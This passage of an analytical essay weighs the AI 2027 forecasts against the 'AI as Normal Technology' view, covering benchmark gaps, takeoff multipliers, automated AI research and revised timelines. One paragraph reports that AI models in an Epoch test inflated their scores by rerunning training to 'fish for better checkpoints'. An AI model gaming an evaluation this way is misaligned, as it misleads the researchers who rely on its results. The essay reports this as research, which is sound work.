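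The estimates are rough. For a typical change, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. The models agreed well about which changes were bigger, so the rise over time is more reliable than any single estimate. Epoch also had no group of engineers working without AI for comparison.

Anthropic's staff merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), the METR researcher who led the time-horizon work, argues that if the new code is as good as the old, every standard economic model still implies that researchers get more than twice as much done. He notes that others at METR disagree. Under the simplified formula that the adoption section used for Demirer and colleagues' results, eight times the code with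 the same human effort raises output by only 26 percent. Kwa's conclusion depends on people turning extra code into extra research more easily than programmers turned it into finished software in Demirer and colleagues' results.

### A discount, a lag or a ceiling?

The gap that these studies measure could behave in three ways as AI improves. With a constant *discount*, real results are always the same fraction of the test score. With a *lag*, real results reach today's test score some months later. With a *ceiling*, real results stop improving at some level however high the test score goes. If s(t) is the test score at time t and r(t) is the result on real work, then

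discount: r(t) = d × s(t)

lag: r(t) = s(t − L)

ceiling: r(t) never rises above c

where d is a fraction, L a number of months and c a level below full marks.

For time horizons, which have no upper limit, a discount is equivalent to a lag. Lifland's factor of twenty between HCAST and real work, for example, amounts to a lag of about 19 months if the doubling time is constant. The two differ for scores out of 100, because a discount limits how high real results can go. If real results are always half the test score, they can never exceed 50 percent, but if they only lag behind it, they can eventually reach 100 percent.

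AI 2027's second method adds up months for each thing that RE-Bench leaves out, which makes sense only if AI's shortfall is a lag and enough progress would supply every missing skill. If AI hit a ceiling on work with vague goals, for example, adding months would never produce a superhuman coder. A ceiling would support the argument of "AI as Normal Technology", because people would keep the part of the work that AI couldn't do. But the argument doesn't depend on a ceiling, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect the social effects to take decades even if AI can do the whole job.

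Apart from METR's maintainer study, the recent results fit a constant discount badly. Across four models, FrontierCode scores rose from 9 percent to 36 percent of SWE-bench Pro scores. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in under eight months, which was impossible on any benchmark with a score already above 20 percent. In METR's study, maintainers' scores averaged about 57 percent of the test scores. If that ratio were fixed, maintainers' scores would rise 12 points a year more slowly than the test scores, and METR observed a difference of 9.6 points. But METR's error margin is wide enough to allow a simple lag as well, and the newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

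Scores on work of this kind show no sign of a ceiling yet. An AI now clears every blocker on about half or more of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, far more than the judgments of METR's maintainers would have suggested in 2025. On the Remote Labor Index, AI's odds of success (successes divided by failures) doubled about every three months. If that continued, AI would match professionals on half of the projects by early 2027. Better scaffolds explain part of the past rise, so this projection is more a test of the lag view than a forecast. If the best score on the index stayed near 20 or 30 percent through 2027, that would suggest a ceiling.

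The trend across model generations therefore suggests that results on real work lag behind test scores, at least for self-contained work with a clear brief. The lag was about ten months in the one case where the data allow an estimate, which is writing code that maintainers would accept. This is evidence for AI 2027, but it doesn't confirm its particular numbers, because each study measures only the part of the gap that its designers thought to include.

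The best remaining argument for "AI as Normal Technology" is that the tests leave out parts of real work. When Cognition made its tasks bigger and its maintainers more demanding, every model's score fell, and another round of changes next year could lower scores again. Narayanan and Kapoor would call this another false summit. But the strongest models' scores fell much less. Opus 5.5 kept 83 percent of its earlier score and Kimi K3 kept 40 percent, so added realism seems to lower a model's score less as the model improves. If that holds for the next set of demands, and for work where nobody can write the demands down in advance, the lag will keep shrinking. It is doubtful that it holds for the second kind of work, which matters most for AI research because much of that research involves deciding what is worth doing.

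## Could automated AI research get round slow adoption?

The fast ending of AI 2027 could happen even if hospitals, law firms and factories took up AI slowly. The leading company puts its superhuman coder, an AI that matches the company's best engineer at any coding task, to work on AI research, and that research soon produces an AI far better than people at everything else. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives a median estimate of about a year from the coder to superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main limits on AI lie outside the lab and that a better model can't remove them.

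### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, and that the company then trains its models with no more computing power than before, so all further progress has to come from better algorithms and data. They focus on software because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while better chips take a long time to manufacture in bulk.

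AI 2027 measures AI's contribution with a *progress multiplier*, how many times faster algorithms improve with AI's help than without it. At a multiplier of 25, one week of research with AI makes as much progress as people alone would make in 25 weeks.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
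| Superhuman coder | Match the best engineer at coding for AI research | 5 | 4 (with a 15% chance of 0) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the best human at all of AI research | 25 | 19 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Beat the best researcher by twice the margin that the best has over the company's median | 250 | 95 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | Beat the best professional by a similar margin at every mental task | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

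The multiplier climbs exponentially from one milestone to the next. If people alone would need T years to cross a gap, and the multiplier rises from a to b on the way, the calendar time is roughly

T × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For the first gap, this gives 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) / 1.61, or about five months. The 19-year gap takes between three and four months, and the 95-year gap takes about two. So 118 years of human research would take about ten months. The formula is a reader's simplification, but its results are close to those of Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation.

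The length of the path therefore depends almost entirely on the multipliers. If the multiplier reached 25 and stayed there, the same path would take about five years. If it stayed at 5, the path would take almost 24 years, which is close to the "decades" of the normal-technology view, though for a different reason. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 percent range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, but it reflects only their uncertainty about how long people alone would need. They list uncertainty about the multipliers among the things they had no time to model.

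### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make writing code about 100 times faster, but experiments would still take time to run and researchers would still have to interpret them. They then list ways that faster coding could save experiment time and multiply the guesses together. A company could give all its computing power to its best project for a while (1.5 to 3 times faster), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs before they waste a run (1.2 to 2) and test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5). They subtract a little because the coders would all be copies with the same blind spots. The product is 5.8, which they round down to 5. Lifland used 8.5 for the same milestone in his forecast of when the coder would arrive, so the forecasters weren't very sure of these numbers.

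The same approach gave a speed-up of 417 times for the superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that was too high and relied on two estimates from surveys, which came to 26 and 24. For one of these, five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 AI copies of every colleague, working 30 times as fast. Their guesses about overall progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this because only about half of progress comes from software, then multiply by 2.5 because the AI would match the best researcher rather than a typical one.

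Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two estimates agreed so well. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both include the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That survey also produced the jump from 25 to 250. The friends' median answer was that replacing typical researchers with ones who have the best judgement about experiments would make progress 3.25 times as fast. The superintelligent AI researcher is defined as two such steps above the best human, which gives a factor of 3.25 squared, or about 10.

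The multiplier of 2,000 assumes that better judgement keeps producing gains far beyond the level of the best humans. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that these gains don't seem to level off among the top researchers, so they probably don't level off just above them. That is a reasonable guess about AI slightly better than the best researchers, but a weak basis for a multiplier that large.

The estimates of how long humans alone would take allow for diminishing returns. Suppose it takes 10 years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and 5 more to match the best one. Those 5 years increase total effort by half. The next gap is twice as wide, so total effort has to grow by half two more times, from 15 years to about 34, which gives the 19 years in the table. If matching the best researcher took 10 more years instead of 5, the next gap would take 60.

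Researchers summarise this feedback loop with a number called r, which is how many times the value of AI's research work doubles when total research effort doubles. The loop speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland's central figures imply an r of about 4. Tom Davidson, who wrote an influential model of AI takeoff, used 2 in 2022 and later lowered his estimate to 1.2. Erdil and Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, think r is probably near or below 1 once the computing power and data needed for experiments are included. In that case, the loop would make AI less than ten times more efficient before it faded. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that such estimates count efficiency gains in existing abilities but leave out the value of new ones, which is harder to measure.

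### Who has to adopt AI

Automated AI research requires only the AI company to change how it works. The AI Futures Project says that inside the labs, worries about slow diffusion "lose most of their force". Nobody has to pass a law or retrain a hospital's staff, and researchers can test a new training method on the company's own computers.

The wider economy comes in only after AI has become superintelligent. In Alexander's account for the project, the labs can then use superintelligence to overcome the remaining barriers, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. In the AI 2027 scenario, the American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones where AI systems can build robots and factories without the usual permits. AI automates most of the economy by about 2029, so adaptation takes a year or two after superintelligence instead of the decades that Narayanan and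 Kapoor expect.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also have to assume that skill at AI research carries over to everything else. They expect much of it to transfer, particularly with training environments designed to teach general skills. They treat the move from AI research to all mental work as about half the size of one earlier jump. In their median case, an AI that is superhuman only at AI research becomes superhuman at medicine, diplomacy and business within about two months.

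### Limits outside the lab

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote little about self-improvement in 2025 because they didn't think it would lead to superintelligence. In their guide, they say that external bottlenecks hold back the building of powerful AI systems as well as their use. Drug trials are a clear example. To learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, someone has to give it to patients and wait five years, however capable the AI that designed it. A better AI might reduce the number of trials by proposing fewer bad drugs, but it couldn't shorten this trial.

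"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will gradually take over more of AI development, without a single moment when self-improvement begins. Alexander agrees, because an exponential curve has no jumps. He compares the curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual at every millimetre, and adds, "But you still wouldn't want to ski down it." On this point the two sides disagree only about how steep the curve is.

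The September 2025 guide said that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement and that the field had many more unsolved research problems than expected. The guide made an exception for self-improvement only in a footnote, but by July 2026 Narayanan had turned that exception into a condition on the whole framework. He takes the possibility of self-improvement seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it".

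This is a retreat from April 2025, when the essay applied its argument even to arbitrarily fast progress in AI methods. The exception is also hard to apply, because AI 2027 doesn't predict a discontinuity. If AI research went from twice its old speed to 25 times over eighteen months, Alexander would call that the intelligence explosion, while Narayanan could say that nothing discontinuous had happened. Neither has named a speed that would settle the disagreement.

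### Can better learning replace experience?

Narayanan and Kapoor blame the slow development of self-driving cars on the need to learn on real roads. Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive within months, practising only occasionally, and that a few can manage after as little as ten hours. He attributes the difference to *data efficiency*, or how much a learner gets from each example. If future AI systems could learn as efficiently as teenagers, learning to drive would no longer take them decades, and he sees no reason why they should stop at the human level. He makes the same argument about knowledge of society, since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of conversations a day to learn from.

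The teenager arrives at the first lesson with sixteen years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do, so ten hours is too low a figure to judge an AI against. An AI might also bring general knowledge to the task, so this doesn't defeat Alexander's point.

A more serious problem is that even a car that has learned to drive safely must still be shown to do so. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death. To be 95 percent confident that driverless cars do at least as well, a tester needs them to drive about three times that distance, or 240 million miles, without a death. That would take a thousand cars, each covering 100,000 miles a year, almost two and a half years. Better learning doesn't reduce the distance. Examiners can trust a teenager after a short test because a century of records shows how people who pass go on to drive.

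So Alexander's reply works best where people can use a result without first proving it safe, as they mostly can in research inside an AI company. It works much less well for medicine and transport, unless governments accept weaker evidence.

Current models also seem to be poor at the kind of learning Alexander has in mind. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes EBR-bench, which tests whether an AI gets better at a complicated board game by playing it. The results suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience. This may soon change, because agents' learning speed on a set of 134 long tasks with plenty of feedback has roughly doubled every three months across model generations.

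### The Goodhart singularity

Even an AI that learns efficiently needs something to learn from. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI companies have almost nothing suitable for teaching an AI most jobs, and that automated researchers confined to a data centre couldn't produce it. The title refers to *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. An AI that improved itself against its own tests would appear to approach superintelligence while getting better only at the tests.

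Reed begins with how AI companies now add skills to their models. Mechanize, a firm that builds practice environments for AI models, says each one takes an engineer about a week and is meant to fix a single failure. Reed takes this as a sign that models get better at what they practise, not at everything at once. Models improved fastest at coding because the internet is full of actual code. For most other work, it has advice and commentary but no record of anyone doing the job: "There is no Github for closing a Series B" (a round of start-up funding). Training a model on that material is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

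Better data efficiency doesn't help much here, because there is no data to learn from. Researchers could try to simulate the missing practice, but if they have never seen a job done well, they can't tell whether their simulation of it is accurate. Reed also argues that some of the information doesn't exist yet. For example, nobody knows whether customers will like a new restaurant until it opens and they choose whether to eat there.

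A lab could get round slow adoption by building an AI that learns extremely fast once deployed. Reed doubts that anyone could tell a good learning method from a bad one without testing it on a wide range of real problems. This is the least convincing part of the argument, because AI companies already have varied problems to use, in games, mathematics, software and old scientific data. Human learning also evolved without exposure to modern tasks such as filing tax returns, yet people can learn to do them.

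AI companies also have contact with the outside world. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users. Reed acknowledges that companies can use their own AI for coding and some legal and marketing work. They could also build factories and record the workers, though Reed thinks that would be slow and expensive.

Reed's argument has little effect on the early part of the takeoff forecast, since AI research happens in code and its results can often be scored. It casts much more doubt on the two months the forecast allows for an AI researcher to become superhuman at everything else. On this view, slow adoption delays AI's abilities as well as their effects, because companies can get the practice AI lacks only by using it in the economy. That goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow effects however capable AI becomes. Reed still thinks the world almost certainly won't look normal in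 50 years.

### What automated research has managed so far

AI already does a lot of the routine work of AI research. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model called Luna from a fairly vague prompt. Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes a model's skills and behaviour. Anthropic said in June 2026 that people made less than 10% of the decisions about direction in its incremental research, but also said that nobody had yet achieved full recursive self-improvement.

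Inventing a method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a post-training technique. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper on that method and had no internet access, but each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time. After a correction for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by reusing older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

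Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This is a small example of Goodhart's law, and people had to check all the work to find it.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training but still didn't match it, so executing a known idea was difficult too. The test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on it than models from a year earlier would have.

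Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without a benchmark score. They gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of one unpublished paper each. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and chips for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 1 and 2 out of 6.

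The agents did all the engineering without help, although nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. But they lacked judgement. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

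Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had their own answers to compare them with. Narayanan was also on the team, so both he and Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology" together, had a stake in the outcome. But the papers were poor enough that a friendlier reviewer would probably have rejected them too. Kirgis and colleagues themselves raise a larger uncertainty about how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended research. If most of it comes from making small changes and keeping those that raise a score, agents could speed it up a great deal without good judgement.

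Evidence from the companies conflicts. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). It attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

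Both statements could be true. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is a much looser idea than AI doing the research alone. AI wrote over 75 percent of the lab's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. If new ideas were getting harder to find, progress might also have slowed without AI, and AI's help would show up as a steady pace rather than a faster one. A lab chief promoting four new models also has reasons to describe them favorably.

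METR found a much clearer acceleration at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the extra speed was probably due to AI. If AI supplied between half and all of the extra speed, it made overall progress 1.3 to 2 times as fast. If half of progress comes from software, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, that implies a progress multiplier of 1.7 to 3, compared with the 5 they expect from a superhuman coder. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

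This is the best evidence so far that the loop in AI 2027 has started, but METR's measure is largely an index of benchmark scores. If Reed is right, some of the acceleration is just improvement at tests. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found a sharp rise in public discoveries of software vulnerabilities but no dramatic change in discoveries of optimisations, the category closest to AI research, though labs may be keeping their best optimisations to themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that nearly all the evidence about automated AI research comes from patchy, voluntary company releases, and that the new transparency laws don't cover it.

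## How have the AI 2027 authors changed their forecasts since 2025?

The AI 2027 authors moved their dates several years later in 2025, then brought them forward again during 2026. By November 2026 they again expected AI to take over AI research in 2027, though for different reasons than in April 2025. Most of their revisions concern the *Automated Coder*, a milestone that replaced the superhuman coder. The leading AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland describes the old milestone as similar but somewhat stronger, so the easier definition accounts for a small part of any shift to an earlier date.

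| Median date for the Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | Late 2029 | Early to mid 2032 | none |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | none |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the newer model, published a personal forecast for the first time in August.

### December 2025: later dates from a new model

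The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both April 2025 methods with a single three-stage simulation. The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, the second with an AI that can do all of AI research, and the third with superintelligence. The first stage still starts from METR's time-horizon trend. The authors guess what horizon an Automated Coder would need and convert it into *effective compute* (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms). They then simulate how quickly a company would reach that amount.

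With median settings, the old model forecast full coding automation in 2027 or 2028, and the new one forecasts 2032. The AI Futures Project says most of this change, the biggest since publication, came from better modelling of how AI speeds up research, which moved the authors' views more than any new evidence did. Nobody had measured that speedup. In the April formula, research was already going very fast well before AI could do all the coding. In the new model, each addition of coding help speeds up research less, because the company has limited computing power for experiments.

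Lifland then adjusted the model's date by hand, from late 2030 to mid 2032. He worried about undiscovered mistakes and about a shortage of training data, which the model doesn't represent. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025 and thought it had been right. His 80 percent range ran from mid 2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's date, although his own intuition was that the Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away.

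The forecast time from full coding automation to superintelligence also got longer. It took about a year in the AI 2027 scenario, but Lifland later gave a 30 percent chance of reaching superintelligence within one year of the Automated Coder and a 60 percent chance within three.

### April 2026: a faster trend and a lower bar

Three months later, AI Futures brought the dates forward by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Ten doublings would take 40 or 45 months instead of 55. They cited strong results from new models and METR's switch to new tasks.

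Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. He made the change because Opus 4.6 had impressed him generally, not because of a measurement. In effect, he had decided that the gap between METR's tasks and real engineering was smaller than he had thought.

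Sales supported the same conclusion. Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. AI Futures also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that AI would soon automate their work. It argued that if nobody at the companies expected this by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must be slight evidence for it.

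### August 2026: three inputs instead of one

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) no longer wanted to depend on time horizons alone, and they give two reasons in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree strongly about whether the horizon will grow faster and faster, and that assumption can move the forecast date by years. Both objections had come up in the debate over the April 2025 forecast.

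The authors now combine three estimates of the capability needed for an Automated Coder, based on time horizons, coding uplift and AI company revenue. Uplift gets the most weight. An Automated Coder should, almost by definition, make coding many times faster, so the required level of uplift is easier to set than the required time horizon was.

Revenue was a side note in December, when the AI Futures Project noted that AI companies' revenue, then about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031 if that growth continued. It admitted there was "something silly" about this extrapolation, since every earlier technology boom had levelled off. The more careful August version links the leading company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to the AI Futures Project, revenue has grown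 tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which is currently rising by about 15 points a year. The project expects growth to slow and uses a rate of five- to sevenfold a year. It then guesses how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder.

Revenue's advantage over the other two measures is that it reflects some of the practical usefulness that benchmarks miss, because customers pay only for what they think they can use. But it also depends on profit margins and on how many of its chips a company sets aside for customers, neither of which is a good indicator of coding ability.

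### The uplift calculation

A simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Uplift counts an engineer working without AI as 1, so the gain from AI is uplift minus one. The authors assume that this gain doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. In general,

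months = 5 × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

where u is today's uplift and 19 is the target minus one. An uplift of 2 needs 4.2 doublings, which take 21 months and lead to May 2028. The full model gives Kokotajlo an earlier date, partly because in it the doublings get shorter as AI nears full automation and AI speeds up its own development.

The starting value is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. In its second trial, METR measured uplifts of 1.04 for new participants and about 1.2 for returning ones. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in an April 2026 survey. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, since METR thinks the trial understated AI's help. The dates below are a reader's calculations, counting from August 2026 and keeping Kokotajlo's other two numbers.

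| Uplift today | Where the figure comes from | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR's trial, new participants | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | METR's trial, returning participants | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff's own reports | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |

The gap between benchmarks and real-world effects now affects the forecast through the choice of that starting figure. In April 2025 Lifland allowed for the gap by raising the time horizon he required. The uplift method doesn't need an adjustment for unrealistic tests, because uplift is supposed to measure real work directly. But the forecaster must decide how far to trust engineers' own reports when the one careful trial found much less uplift. Choosing 1.04 rather than 4 moves the date by 31 months. Lifland and Jurkovic's disagreement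 about the required horizon had moved it by 28 months, assuming steady doubling. The authors are right that they now know the end point better, but they know the starting point much less well.

Subtracting one also makes the method very sensitive when uplift is small. Uplifts of 1.2 and 1.04 would feel almost the same to an engineer, but the first gain is five times as large, which shifts the forecast date by nearly a year. The formula gives no date for METR's first trial, where AI slowed developers down, because doubling a negative gain never gets it to 20.

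The other two numbers matter less. The full model implies a target of about 32 instead of 20, which adds less than four months. Changing the doubling time has a larger effect. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain (uplift minus 1) grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo uses 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who both think uplift is growing more slowly. Starting from an uplift of 2, the Automated Coder arrives after 21 months with a 5-month doubling time and after 15 with a 3.5-month one.

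The authors accept that Anthropic's staff probably exaggerate, but argue that this wouldn't change the doubling time unless the exaggeration was also growing. This is reasonable, but the two surveys are still weak evidence for a growth rate because they differ. According to a footnote from the AI Futures Project, the earlier figure is a median for people chosen from the heaviest Claude Code users, while the later one is a geometric mean.

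A reader of the August post raised a more basic objection: speeding people up is not the same as replacing them. Suppose AI does 95 percent of the coding instantly and none of the other 5 percent. By Amdahl's law, engineers with AI are then exactly 20 times as fast as engineers without it, which meets Kokotajlo's target. But an AI company that lost its engineers would finish nothing, so it would rather give up the AI, and by the authors' definition it wouldn't have an Automated Coder. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. The authors find it unrealistic that some important tasks would always need people. They are probably right about coding, but they are assuming that there is no ceiling, and the uplift figures can't be used to test that assumption.

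### Does it help that the three methods agree?

Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. He had guessed each method's settings without working out the results, and he took the agreement as some reason for confidence. The authors add that they might have unintentionally leaned towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own uplift settings.

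The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share most of their modeling. Each method makes its own estimate of how capable an Automated Coder has to be, but all three use the same simulation to estimate how fast AI will get there, with the same assumptions about computing power and about AI speeding up research. If those assumptions are wrong, all three dates are wrong. The methods also depend on guesses by the same few people, and the uplift method alone can give anything from 13 to 44 months. Even though the methods agreed, Lifland's median was more than two years later than Kokotajlo's.

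The model gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035, but Halstead lowered these to 60 and 80 percent. He thought AI's poor judgement and unreliable behaviour might come to limit its usefulness even as its technical skill improved. But he also cited early results suggesting that Claude Opus 5 could already match human experts at judging research ideas, at least where someone can check the answer.

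### A condition attached to the dates

Since August the forecasts have described what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, the documentation implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of the authors had been assuming there would be none. The AI Futures Project now thinks a forecast that assumes no slowdowns is more informative than one that guesses how likely they are.

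The dates therefore assume that nobody slows down. To use invented numbers, a forecaster might give a 50 percent chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027 on that assumption, and a 30 percent chance that somebody will slow down enough to prevent it. The forecaster's overall chance is then 35 percent, and the median falls later than 2027. The assumption also excludes many of the choices by governments and companies that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to set the pace. A government pause in 2027 would fit their view but leave the AI 2027 forecast untested. The AI 2027 authors are campaigning for such a slowdown.

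### Grading AI 2027 against events

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events in 2025. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 100 percent means exactly on schedule, and put overall progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but they considered this a worse indicator.

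By August their estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent. Some of the rise came from new data, and some may have come from changes in method, because they had dropped older predictions about benchmarks and computing power. They thought the scenario's early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", had been accurate. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects into a national effort in mid 2026, which apparently had not happened, and they counted this as a miss. Their largest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI.

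Kokotajlo also uses the pace of progress to forecast. The scenario puts the Automated Coder at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, that would take 28 months, until mid 2027, and at 60 percent it would take 35 months, until early 2028.

Steve Newman objected that the February average hid the most important number. The authors estimated that AI's uplift to research was only 17 percent of what they had predicted, while the average mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. Newman did note that AI companies' revenue was at 80 percent of the prediction, and one of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since passed the prediction.

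Newman's point is strong because the scenario's fast ending depends on uplift. Benchmark scores could have matched the forecast every month without AI ever speeding up AI research. Slowing the whole schedule to 17 percent of its pace, as Kokotajlo does with 75 percent, would put the Automated Coder's arrival in about the middle of 2035. That would be a poor forecast, since uplift can grow quickly from a low base, but it shows how much the forecast depends on the measure used. The authors explained in August that they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began. They agreed that uplift was behind schedule.

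### November 2026: back to 2027

On 10 November the team published another update, with earlier dates than its August forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher, the second milestone in the team's model, will probably arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. In August even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that an AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

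The main cause was METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the twofold acceleration at Anthropic. The forecasters concluded from this that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They estimated that this was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo's August settings had implied a less than 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

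This result challenges the main correction of December 2025, when the authors pushed their dates back by years because they had come to expect little speed-up before AI could do all the coding. METR's estimate suggests that a large speed-up had already happened. It also shows why the agreement in August was a poor safeguard, since all three methods relied on the same account of how AI speeds up research, and that account turned out to be weak.

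The forecasters then used several quick methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid 2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
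| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improvement | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date and deserves the least trust. The forecasters ran their existing model many times and kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4 percent of the runs passed that test. Those runs may have matched for the wrong reasons, because a result that is very unlikely under a model is also a sign that the model is wrong. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later, because most of the runs that passed the first test had faster growth than 1.2 to 1.7 in six months. The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusions, and they said they had published quickly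 because the matter was urgent.

The whole 2025 forecast depended on METR's time horizons, but none of the six methods starts from them. Benchmarks still matter because METR's estimate relies heavily on them.

### How much can METR's estimate support?

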